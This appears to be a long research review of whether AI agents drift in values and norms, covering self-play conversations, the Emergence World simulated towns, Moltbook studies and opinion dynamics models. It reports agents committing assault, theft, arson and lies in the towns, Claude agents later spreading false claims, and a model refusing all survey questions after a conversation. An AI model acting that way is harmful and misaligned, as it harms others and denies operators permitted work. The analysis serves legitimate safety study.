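An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about and how it is written. Two fund managers' notes on the same oil company, written in the same dry prose, could have very similar embeddings even if one manager wants to buy and the other wants to sell. A model whose text ends up in its own region of embedding space has developed recognizable habits of speech, but this alone doesn't show that it has new preferences.

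Ko and Geiping also asked the models to rate their opinions on a scale from 1 to 5 after every turn, and the ratings often didn't match the embedding results. Grok's replies grew similar to each other whether it was supporting or opposing the statement, but its stated positions stayed apart. In debates with other models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral from either side, and some GPT debaters assigned to oppose the statement came to agree with it. With no assigned side, Grok settled on the supportive half of the scale and Haiku just below the midpoint. These debates don't show a common drift towards one opinion in self-play.

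Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closer to measuring values, because they tested models on other questions after a conversation. Two instances of a model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and an instruction that they had complete freedom. The researchers then gave the model two surveys with the full conversation in its context. One asks whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, in the sense of having purposes. Before the conversation, the models rated the world lower on all four counts than a large human sample had. Afterwards, all four ratings rose and came closer to the human ones.

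The other survey covers beliefs about morality, knowledge and human nature. After a conversation, models were more likely to say that truth and moral standards are relative, that all behaviour is determined and that nature is conscious. They were less likely to favour mechanical explanations. The instruction about freedom changed some answers on its own, but the conversation changed more answers, and by larger amounts.

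The models could have been playing a character that fit the preceding text when they gave these answers. A model that has just written thirty messages about wonder and connection will naturally agree that life contains more beauty than ugliness. Similarly, a summarizing agent whose manager had rejected its work for no reason agreed that society needs restructuring. The survey on morality was given after only one conversation per model, so a different conversation might have produced different answers. Neither survey included choices between outcomes.

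### Does settling make a model dangerous?

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested behaviour by giving models 300 harmful requests, about biology, chemistry, medicine and similar subjects, with and without a finished conversation in the context. A judging model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. To check whether any improvement came from refusing everything, they also gave most of the models 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. At the start, the five models with room to improve answered between 36% and 72% of the harmful requests safely.

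| Model | Where its conversations ended | Safe answers afterwards | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Bliss | Large rise | No rise |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Bliss | Large rise | No rise |
| Qwen3 235B | Bliss | Large rise | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | Mostly earlier phases | Modest rise | About six times as many |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Mostly earlier phases | Very small rise | No marked rise |
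| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bliss | Already near the maximum | Not tested |

This is the best available evidence against treating drift as harm. The models were talking very differently from normal and their stated beliefs had changed, but none of them became easier to misuse. Extra refusals don't explain the improvement in Gemini and DeepSeek, though they might in Grok. Before any conversation, the models refused between 1% and 11% of the harmless requests, so a sixfold increase could leave a model refusing anywhere from about 6% to 66% of them.

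However, a model can also score as safe by being vague. The judge is instructed to count an answer as safe if it gives only general information or seems to miss the point of the request. A model that is still writing poetically after the conversation might answer a question about spreading a disease with a reflection on the fragility of life. That is harmless, but the same habit would make the model useless to a doctor. The test of harmless requests wouldn't reveal this either, because it looks for refusals rather than vague answers. Asking ordinary biology questions after the conversation, and marking the answers for accuracy, would show how much of the safety came from vagueness.

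Bliss may have contributed little to the result. Safe answers rose most after conversations that ended in bliss, but those conversations came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the other conversations came mainly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the difference could simply be between models. DeepSeek also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic. Perhaps any long, calm exchange makes a sudden question about pathogens stand out.

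Lu and colleagues found that models further from the assistant comply with more harmful requests, which seems to suggest the opposite. The two results are compatible if distance from the assistant determines how many characters a model can adopt, and the situation determines which one it does adopt. Lu and colleagues assigned roles that included demons, while two copies thanking each other for their presence are likely to adopt gentler characters. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma very far from the assistant, both began to write mystical, poetic prose, so models in bliss conversations may well be far from the assistant too, though nobody seems to have checked. Researchers could test this by measuring where Qwen3 235B's bliss conversations fall on the Assistant Axis, since the model's weights are public.

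The copies' gentleness is also specific to what they were talking about. They had complete freedom and no reason to want anything from anyone. Two agents that had spent 60 messages complaining about the compliance desk might well answer harmful requests differently. Repeating the experiment with a different opening message could test this.

A conversation can make a model less cooperative without making it dangerous. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of the survey on morality and knowledge with no conversation in its context, but declined all 42 after one. It wrote that the conversation had established how uncertain it was about its own nature, and that it wouldn't go back to "performing certainty". An operator who needed the answers would call this a failure, even if the model's consistency was admirable.

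Agents with real work can fall into the same loop. Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop, then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly because Claudius was giving discounts too freely. The Decoder reproduces a later exchange in which the two congratulated each other on "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". Seymour Cash announced an infinite pipeline across four continents, built in 12 hours and 47 minutes, and mentioned actual takings of $527.

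## Do norms change in societies made up of AI agents?

The evidence that comes closest to showing agents living in a society is from the simulated towns of *Emergence World* and from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In both, an agent's behavior depended heavily on its model and instructions. Other agents could provoke it into breaking rules, but there is little evidence that agents adopted one another's norms, or that norms changed merely because the agents ran for longer.

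A norm is harder to observe than a crime or a post because it includes beliefs about what others do and ought to do. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that conduct alone can't reveal these beliefs. If ten AI fund managers never buy coal shares, they may have a norm against it, or each may run on a model that tends to avoid coal. The difference appears in whether they object when an eleventh manager buys coal shares.

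### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues gave each town ten agents with the same ten jobs, the same rules, more than 120 tools and three credits each. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Each agent had a log, a diary, a file on relationships and a list called its "soul", where it could write core beliefs that were meant to override everything else. The harness put this list into the system prompt at every turn, along with the agent's memories and relationships, so an agent could rewrite part of its own standing instructions.

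Every agent lost energy constantly and died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements to the others and winning votes. They could also propose laws, which needed 70% approval. The rules prohibited assault, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
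|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55% to 85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

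The crime totals come from the summary that Akkil and colleagues published on their company's website. The breakdown in their paper adds up to only 237 crimes for the mixed town. The totals may differ because the project's online description lists intimidation as a crime, while the paper lists only punches, thefts and arson.

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what they needed to survive, which is a failure of competence. The Claude agents went furthest in making rules, passing twelve measures within the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Akkil and colleagues suspect that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals, given the 98% approval rate, and they did not measure whether the agents obeyed the new rules. The agents kept legislating in the same way for two weeks, even as the rules themselves changed.

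### Did the towns get worse with time?

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the models having ample time to develop distinct personalities. This is hard to reconcile with the Grok town's log, which records the first punch within hours of the start. Over the next 90 minutes the agents moved on to threats and theft, and by the end of the first day five of the ten had broken the rules.

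Akkil and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each of the 70,489 actions in the five towns as a violation or not, and published the totals by date. On the first date, it flagged 51 actions in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town, 5 in the mixed town and none in the other two. The three towns with flagged actions were the three violent ones, so a one-day test would have been enough to identify them. They ranked in the same order by average flags per day over the full runs.

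It would not have predicted how bad they became. In the Gemini town, the labelling model flagged an average of 37 items a day over the first eight dates and 77 a day over the last eight. This seems to conflict with the town's running total of completed crimes, which rises almost in a straight line, implying a nearly steady crime rate. However, the model also flagged failed attempts and mere mentions, such as an agent noting in its memory that it had stolen credits. Flags can therefore rise without an increase in the crime rate, because agents have more past crimes to write about. Together, the two measures are consistent with a modest worsening, but not with runaway growth.

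The mixed town has a better candidate for change over time. One of its Gemini agents, Flora, set fire to 3 buildings on day 4 and 12 on day 12. Flora's conduct may have drifted, or Flora may have been caught in a feud, since the harness reminded each agent of its enemies at every turn. Placing a copy of Flora with an empty relationship file in the town on day 12 would help distinguish the two. The figures are also uncertain, because Flora's total is 56 fires in the paper's account of the episode but 28 in its table of violations.

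After about eleven days, the mixed town's crime total stopped rising. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler cause, mentioned in the website summary, is that seven of the ten agents died. One of them was Mira, another Gemini agent, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira had committed 102 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown, so its removal alone would have sharply reduced the crime rate.

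The clearest sign of late change comes from the most peaceful town. The Claude agents' only confirmed violations were lies, and none of the 29 flagged ones occurred in the first nine dates. All of them fell in the last eight. Because an agent that tells the same lie to five neighbours gets five flags, Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 amount to about six episodes. If each episode were equally likely to fall on any of the 17 dates, all six would land in the last eight only about 1% of the time:

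(8/17)⁶ ≈ 0.01

Something probably changed, though this is a pattern picked out after the fact in a single run. Eighteen of the flags were for begging under false pretences. Credits may have become scarcer, or the agents may have learned that begging worked, and in either case they faced a different choice than on day 1. The other eleven were for agreeing to spread false claims as declared experiments, to see how the town would respond. Akkil and colleagues link these to the town's own articles on testable claims, which rewarded such experiments. If they are right, the agents passed a rule in favour of honest research and then lied to comply with it. That would be a real change in norms, made by the group and visible in its conduct, without bad influence from another model.

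### Crimes in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues use "normative drift" to mean that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. That dependence could exist from the first day and never grow, so it need not involve change over time. The researchers' evidence comes from the mixed town, where the violations break down as follows.

| Agent | Model | Violence | Theft | Arson | Total |
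|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two agents committed 91% of the violations, and most of the others rarely broke a rule. This is evidence against the town having developed a norm of violence.

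The website summary reports that Claude agents adopted coercive tactics in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence in the table comes from one agent, Kade, whose three violations all belong to one episode. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the public library twice each, Kade threatened Flora ("You burned my home twice") and then stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in its 4,122 actions in the mixed town.

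This looks like retaliation. If Kade had come to accept theft as normal, it would presumably have stolen from someone who hadn't burned its house down, or stolen again later. The contrast with the Claude town is also less sharp than it seems. An agent with Kade's role there took 1,826 actions without a violation. If the chance of such an episode were about one in 4,122 per action in both towns, an agent would get through that many actions without one about 64% of the time. The contrast is stronger when the other Claude agents are included. The mixed town's two Claude agents had one episode in 8,168 actions. At that rate, the chance of no episode in the Claude town would be about 11%, assuming all ten of its agents were about as active as Kade's counterpart. The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence on whether Claude agents pick up bad habits from others.

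The Grok agents changed much more, with a violation rate in the mixed town less than a tenth of the rate in their own. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. But the Grok agents did not match the average of the other seven agents, who broke rules in about 1.6% of their actions, compared with only 0.4% for the Grok agents. They may have copied the typical neighbour and ignored the two worst offenders.

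They may also just have had fewer fights to join. Violence in the Grok town came in chains, where one agent would answer a punch with a threat and another would answer a threat with a theft. Such a chain needs two agents willing to continue it. If each offence provokes r more on average, and r is below 1, one unprovoked offence leads to a total of 1/(1 − r) offences, counting the first. That total is 10 when r is 0.9 and 1.25 when r is 0.2. Replacing most of an agent's neighbours with calmer ones could therefore prevent most of its violations without changing how it responds to a punch.

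Grok agents also filled all ten roles in the Grok town but were only the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town, so a fair comparison covers only those three roles in both towns. The mixed town was run with only one assignment of roles to models, so its results can't separate the effect of being a resource strategist from the effect of running on Gemini. Repeating the run with the roles shuffled would separate the two effects.

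### Prompts that invite crime

The towns' instructions encouraged some of the conduct that the study counted. Each agent had a need called influence. According to the system prompt, it could restore this need by writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted, or asserting "social dominance" through acts that included punching and threatening, though the same passage then described physical violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which may well lead an agent to consider what sort of character it is playing.

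The conflict mediator was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations among the suggested means, and the intelligence specialist's role description included the phrase "Take what you can". But these instructions don't fully determine how agents behave. The Claude agents had the same role descriptions and burned nothing, and the conflict mediator in the mixed town committed only three violations.

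Researchers who study norms among agents often build the stakes into the prompt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment on whether agents punish those who fail to punish cheats. When the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of the ten runs, and agents punished those who punished cheating. The prompt evidently mattered, but so did chance, because the other eight runs used the same prompt and did not end that way. Someone who saw only one run could have misjudged the prompt's effect.

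*Emergence World* gives results from only one run per town, which is a serious limitation, although Akkil and colleagues report that each town's general character was the same whenever they repeated the run. The choice of models is another limitation. They picked versions cheap enough to run for two weeks, and the models called "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" may behave differently from their makers' best models. Some of the differences between the towns may be due to differences in the models' abilities.

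Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) have since independently rebuilt the town in *Guardrails Between Agents*. The original engine isn't public, so they worked from the released prompts, profiles, constitution and logs. They used only Grok agents, because the Grok town had been the most violent, and ran 79 shorter simulations across four preregistered studies. They report that their baseline reproduced the original result, so the violence was not unique to the original run.

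Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found large differences between runs with identical rules. In one of the four studies, a single agent committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes, which they attribute to its prompt. So a violent town may contain one agent whose role description leads it to commit crimes and nine that mostly follow the rules. Calling this a breakdown of the town's norms would be misleading. All three researchers helped design the rule-enforcing software that the studies test, so their claims for the software call for more caution than these findings do.

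Nobody seems to have repeated the full 15-day run with newer models. Akkil and colleagues have announced a second season with models including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. Running a reasoning version of Grok in the same town under the same prompts would at least show how much of the violence was specific to one model version.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only agents can post, comment and vote. It has topic-based communities called submolts. People take part by setting up an agent and connecting it. Moltbook avoids some of the problems of a designed town because nobody assigned the agents needs or gave them a tool for arson, but researchers have much less control over it.

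The most careful test of whether agents there influence one another comes from Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in a society of agents, beyond whatever change would have happened anyway. For every agent with at least ten posts, they turned each post into an embedding, averaged the embeddings of the earlier half and the later half, and computed

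drift = 1 − cos(early average, late average)

The result is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction. Drift was generally modest and had no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average content as towards it.

The agents that posted most drifted least, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that these agents settle on a persona early. Much of this pattern would appear even if no agent changed. If an agent writes n posts that vary randomly around a fixed average with variance σ², the squared distance between the averages of the first and second halves of its posts is about 4σ²/n. An agent with 10 posts would seem to have moved about three times as far as one with 100, so some of the modest movement was probably noise rather than drift.

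The researchers then tested whether agents adapted to votes. They divided each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and compared the most and least popular 30% of each block with the next block. The next block moved neither closer to the popular posts nor away from the unpopular ones, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Finally, they compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on another agent's post with its 20 posts after. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the result was much the same for posts picked at random from the same day.

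The comment test could miss some influence. Agents presumably comment on subjects they have recently been writing about, so without any influence the similarity would tend to fall after they comment. A small influence that raised the similarity would only offset this fall. The embeddings would also barely change if an agent learned to be more polite about the same subjects, although a separate check on word sequences found no adaptation either.

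*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the agents had so little effect on each other. In nine days of data from 27,269 agents, only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. About 89% of comments replied directly to a post rather than another comment, and no thread went more than four replies deep. Just over half of all comments were exact copies of a template. The agents wrote at length about governance, religion and community but hardly conversed, which Zhang and colleagues call the illusion of sociality.

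Votes were a poor signal too. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the data, and another popular post included working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. Scores on Moltbook therefore didn't measure the community's opinion, so an agent could ignore its score without ignoring that opinion.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a society that matured in three phases. In the first two days, up to two thirds of posts concerned identity, as agents introduced themselves. By the fifth day that share had fallen to 14%, and governance and economics had become the main topics. The average sentiment of posts fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. But the platform grew from 149 agents to more than 27,000 in a week, so nearly all the agents posting at the end were newcomers. Their arrival, and the fact that an agent introduces itself only once, could explain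 the whole shift. Finding out whether any agent's interests changed would require following the same agents throughout, as Li and colleagues did.

### Did Moltbook's communities develop norms?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*. They studied 148,335 agents over about a month and report that agents converge on their communities' norms, enforce them, and drift from their personas when rewarded.

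For the first claim, they took the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts and used software to cluster the posts in each. They showed a language model the ten posts closest to the centre of each cluster and asked whether they displayed a clear norm. The model found at least one such cluster in 130 submolts, or 69%. This shows that most of these communities contain recurring kinds of post, but it doesn't show convergence, which would require the posts to become more alike over time. Li and colleagues found that posts across the platform stopped becoming more alike after about three days. The ten most central posts in any cluster are also bound to resemble each other, so the method needs a comparison with clusters made from randomly mixed communities.

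The two studies are compatible if agents join communities that already suit them. About 86% of the agents took part in only one submolt. If agents configured to talk about trading join the trading community, it will have a recognizable style from the start without any agent changing. Researchers could test this with Feng and colleagues' data by comparing a newcomer's first post in a community with its tenth, or by checking whether the few agents that post in several communities write differently in each.

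The evidence of enforcement is better, because a norm, unlike a habit, includes a belief about what others ought to do, and objecting to someone's conduct comes close to expressing that belief. In February, posts trading tokens in a system called mbc-20 flooded Moltbook, including unrelated communities. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in these communities that discussed the flood, and 305 of them were complaints. So some agents expected others to stay on topic. But they probably learned that expectation in training, since the text that models learn from is full of people complaining about spam. The complaints were also few compared with the roughly 600,000 token posts.

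The claim about personas is the most relevant to drift, but it is weak. Feng and colleagues compared what agents wrote with their stated personas and found that average similarity fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh. But when the researchers matched texts with other agents' personas at random, the median similarity was 0.491. The scores therefore started barely above chance and ended slightly below it, so the agents' writing hardly reflected their personas even at the start. The introductions that agents write when they join could account for the higher score on the first day.

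They also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their persona after their most upvoted post than before it. The analysis had no comparison group, so this could just be the same general decline. Splitting each agent's history at a randomly chosen post would show how much of the fall is related to votes. The token flood may also have contributed, because a line of trading code doesn't resemble any agent's persona. Li and colleagues' test used shuffled votes as a comparison and found no effect.

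One result from Feng and colleagues suggests that agents react to each other in the moment. When the first comment under a post was hostile, 25.9% of the comments that followed were hostile too, compared with 11.1% when it wasn't. But a touchy subject could have caused both the first hostile comment and the later ones. If the first comment did provoke the others, that resembles Kade's revenge on Flora more than the adoption of a norm, because the result doesn't show whether agents stay hostile in the next thread.

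### The people behind the agents

Every agent on Moltbook has a human owner, who can tell it what to post and change its instructions at any time. A sudden change in an agent's posts may therefore result from a change in the owner's plans.

Much of what seemed to be collective behaviour on Moltbook was probably a few people running many agents. On 9 February, 96% of all posts were token posts, which on a chart of post topics would look like a new norm adopted overnight. Zhang and colleagues had already found the same kind of post in earlier data, where 136 agent names had published one identical message 2,411 times. They found signs of shared control, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. Posting also peaked during North American and European working hours, though agents can post at any hour. Feng and colleagues cite a separate analysis that traced many of the platform's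 viral episodes to humans.

Owners can also make agents look more stable than they are. Many of the agents read a configuration file called SOUL.md, which describes who they are supposed to be. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which behaviour depended mainly on this file, changing strongly when the file was edited and very little in response to social feedback. Rereading the same description before every post keeps pulling an agent back towards its original behaviour, so the inertia that Li and colleagues measured may come from the file as much as from the model. Some owners let agents edit the file themselves, and *Behavioral Determinants* mentions documented cases of personality drift and hostile behaviour that followed. These agents would be the most interesting to study separately, because a platform-wide average would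 hide changes in their behaviour.

*Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of the platform, separates the influence of instructions from that of models by examining how agents responded when the platform changed its rules. Hard constraints changed agents' behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and commented, but agents largely ignored unenforced guidance. The study attributes their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which stayed the same throughout, to the underlying models. All of these patterns could arise without agents learning from one another.

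### Time and company

The evidence that norms change over time comes from a few episodes in single runs, and the strongest is the lying late in the Claude town's run. Moltbook adds little support, but it is also a weak test, because some of its agents may not remember earlier threads and so can't accumulate much from a month of them. Li and colleagues list memory as a feature of the platform's agents, whereas *Form Without Function* describes agents without persistent memory. Whether an agent has memory probably depends on its owner.

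The evidence that neighbours change what an agent does is stronger than the evidence that they change what it considers acceptable. Agents' conduct varied with their neighbours in the towns, where they shared rooms, held lasting grudges and had something to lose. On Moltbook, where they received template comments from strangers, they carried on as before. The Moltbook results don't show that agents are immune to influence, and the town results don't show that bad company corrupts them.

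The researchers could separate the two questions with one more experiment. The day after Kade robbed Flora, they could copy Kade into a peaceful Claude town, once with its notes and once without. If neither copy stole anything, Kade had only been reacting to Flora. If only the copy with notes stole, the change was stored in the notes. A third copy, which had spent the same ten days among peaceful Claude agents before meeting Flora, would show whether time alone had any effect. If it retaliated no sooner than a fresh agent whose home Flora burned on day 1, the ten days had made no difference.

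## What opinion dynamics models predict about drift

Copying Kade into other towns would show whether its neighbours had changed it, but not how far a group of agents would be expected to move or where it would settle. Opinion dynamics models predict both. In these models, each member of a group holds an opinion, represented as a number, and updates it after exposure to the opinions of others. Social scientists built the models to describe people. *Models of Social Influence*, a 2017 review of the field by Flache, Mäs and colleagues, counts a belief, an attitude or a behaviour, such as how fast someone drives, as an opinion.

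Suppose ten AI fund managers discuss oil shares once a day. An opinion of −1 means never buying them, and +1 means buying them whenever they pay best.

### Averaging keeps a group within its starting range

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

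Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of member i in round t, n is the number of members, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j's opinion. Each member also weights its own opinion. No weight is negative, and each member's weights add up to 1.

Two managers who start at +1 and −1 and weigh both opinions equally will meet at 0 after one round. Suppose instead that the first gives its own opinion a weight of 0.9 and the other's 0.1, while the second gives its own 0.7 and the first's 0.3. The gap between them then shrinks by 40% each round, and they converge on +0.5. A group can therefore settle away from its initial average just because some members give less weight to others' opinions than other members do.

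*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) states that this process leads to consensus from any starting opinions if, after enough rounds, every two members give some weight to the same member, directly or through others. If managers 1 and 2 listen only to each other, and 3 and 4 do the same, each pair reaches its own agreement. Consensus also fails if two managers each adopt the other's opinion, because they swap positions forever.

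An average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so averaging can't make a group more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. Ten managers who start between +0.2 and +0.6 might agree on +0.55, but they can't reach +0.9. If a real group of agents that started in that range reached +0.9, and the measurements were accurate, averaging alone could not explain it.

The weights agents give each other may also change during a long run. An agent's context fills with its own earlier output, so other agents' messages might count for less each day. Hegselmann and Krause work through a case with two members, one of which never changes its opinion. If the other gives that opinion a weight of 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, the two still end in agreement, though slowly. If the weight is 1/t², the second member moves only halfway towards the first. The results differ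 because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … does not. So whether a growing record of its own views protects an agent from its neighbours' influence depends on how quickly their share of the weight falls.

### Keeping some weight on the first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen (1990) added an anchor to DeGroot's rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

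The new terms are xᵢ(0), the member's first opinion, and gᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its attachment to that opinion. A member with gᵢ = 0 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with gᵢ = 1 never changes its opinion.

Suppose the two managers at +1 and −1 still weigh both opinions equally, but each now gives half the weight to their own starting opinion and half to the average of the two current opinions. That average is 0, so after one round the first manager is at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = +0.5 and the second is at −0.5. The average is still 0, so every later round gives the same result and they never agree.

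In this model, lasting disagreement is normal. Hegselmann and Krause show that, given enough positive weights, the group reaches consensus only if all the members with some attachment to their first opinions agreed at the start. They repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person listens to nobody and stays at 75. With the same weights but no attachment to first opinions, all four would have ended at 75.

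An agent with a fixed persona in its system prompt seems to fit this model well, since it rereads the same description before every reply. The attachment g would then measure how strongly the persona anchors the agent's opinions. But the equation anchors each member to its first opinion, which may differ from the persona. If a manager whose persona favours oil shares gives a lukewarm answer about them on the first day, the equation keeps pulling its opinion back towards that answer, while the system prompt would presumably pull it towards the persona.

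### Why listening to similar views leaves separate camps

In bounded confidence models, members ignore opinions too far from their own. According to Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), two groups introduced the idea independently in 2000.

One version comes from Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*. Two members with opinions x and x′ meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold d, both move closer:

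new x = x + μ(x′ − x)

new x′ = x′ + μ(x − x′)

When two agents interact, their opinions move closer together unless they differ by more than a threshold d, in which case neither changes. The number μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far they move. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, a low threshold leaves several clusters, at most about 1/(2d), not counting a few agents near the ends of the scale. A threshold of 0.5 gives one cluster, and 0.2 gives about two. The value of μ mainly affects how long the clusters take to form.

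In Hegselmann and Krause's version, all members update at once, and each adopts the simple average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own, including its own. In their simulations, 625 members started with random opinions between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. With ε = 0.15 the members ended in two camps, and with ε = 0.25 they all agreed.

A group can split even when its opinions form an unbroken chain, with every member within ε of the next. Kurz and Rambau (2014) give an example in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*. With ε = 0.1, twelve members start at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. In the first round, the two at 0 have nobody below them, so they move up to 0.033. The member at 0.1 hears both of them but only one member above, so it moves down to 0.075. The member at 0.2 hears one neighbour on each side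 and stays where it is. The gap between the third and fourth members is now 0.125, which is more than ε, and they never influence each other again. The same thing happens at the other end, and after three rounds the group has settled into five clusters.

These clusters are left over from the original disagreement. They are no further apart than the most distant members were at the start, and no members have become hostile. Deffuant and colleagues also simulated members with yes-or-no views on many subjects, and found that members of different surviving clusters held unrelated views rather than opposite ones.

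Bounded confidence can still move a whole group towards one end of the scale. When Hegselmann and Krause let members consider opinions further to their right than to their left, the consensus moved to the right, and a strong enough bias produced a large camp near the right-hand end. Language models could have a similar bias. The coding agents that gave up speed for security, but rarely the reverse, may have been more receptive to arguments for caution. A population of such agents could end near the cautious extreme without any agent going beyond the range of opinions present at the start.

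### What makes opinions more extreme

Robert Abelson, who worked on models of this kind in the 1960s, noticed that nearly all of them ended in agreement and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a community divided into two camps. Bounded confidence produces such camps but doesn't drive them further apart. A model needs something that pushes opinions outward to do that. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such additions from later work, amplification and repulsion.

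Under repulsion, two members who disagree move apart when they meet. A simple version reverses the sign in the pairwise rule:

new x = x − μ(x′ − x)

If both members do this, the gap between them grows by a factor of 1 + 2μ at each meeting. With μ = 0.1, two managers who start at +0.1 and −0.1 reach about +0.62 and −0.62 after ten meetings, and the ends of the scale at the thirteenth. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, build repulsion into their simulation. A language model that rejects its partner's argument moves one step away from the partner's opinion.

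Reinforcement, or amplification, can drive opinions to one extreme or two without any disagreement, depending on who listens to whom. Suppose each manager adopts the average opinion of those it listens to and then exaggerates it by 10%, up to the limits of the scale. If everyone listens to everyone and the average starts at only +0.05, the group reaches +1 after 32 rounds. If the same managers instead formed two closed subgroups with averages of +0.4 and −0.3, the subgroups would reach opposite ends of the scale within 13 rounds.

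Social psychologists call a group's move to a shared extreme "group polarization", which is confusing because the group hasn't split. Flache and colleagues distinguish it from polarization into opposed factions. Both raise the average distance from neutral, so a study of agents that reports only growing extremity can't tell them apart. Measuring the spread of opinions can distinguish them, because the spread falls when everyone moves to one end and rises when the group splits.

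### Wandering, pull or influence

An agent's opinion can move for reasons that have nothing to do with its neighbours. The simplest is a random walk, in which each step adds a small accidental change to the last position:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η(t)

If the changes η are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², the variance of the final position after t steps is tσ². With σ = 0.05, the typical distance from the start is 0.25 after 25 steps and 0.5 after 100. Repeated runs would end on both sides of the start, and their average would stay near it, even though a single run that ends 0.5 away may look like a steady change in one direction.

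If the agent has an attractor, its opinion follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + k[a − x(t)] + η(t)

where a is the position of the attractor and k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance that the agent covers at each step. This is the simple model of compounding errors with λ = 1 − k. On average, the agent moves fast at first and then slows down, and the variance across runs levels off at σ²/[k(2 − k)]. With k = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the typical distance from the attractor stays near 0.11, even after thousands of steps.

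Starting runs from different positions is the usual test for an attractor, and it also distinguishes this model from the earlier ones. In DeGroot's model, Friedkin and Johnsen's model and bounded confidence models, a lone agent keeps its starting opinion because it has no others to average with its own. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues saw populations move without any discussion, so explaining their result requires a model in which agents' opinions can change without interaction.

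The patterns that identify the three processes are as follows.

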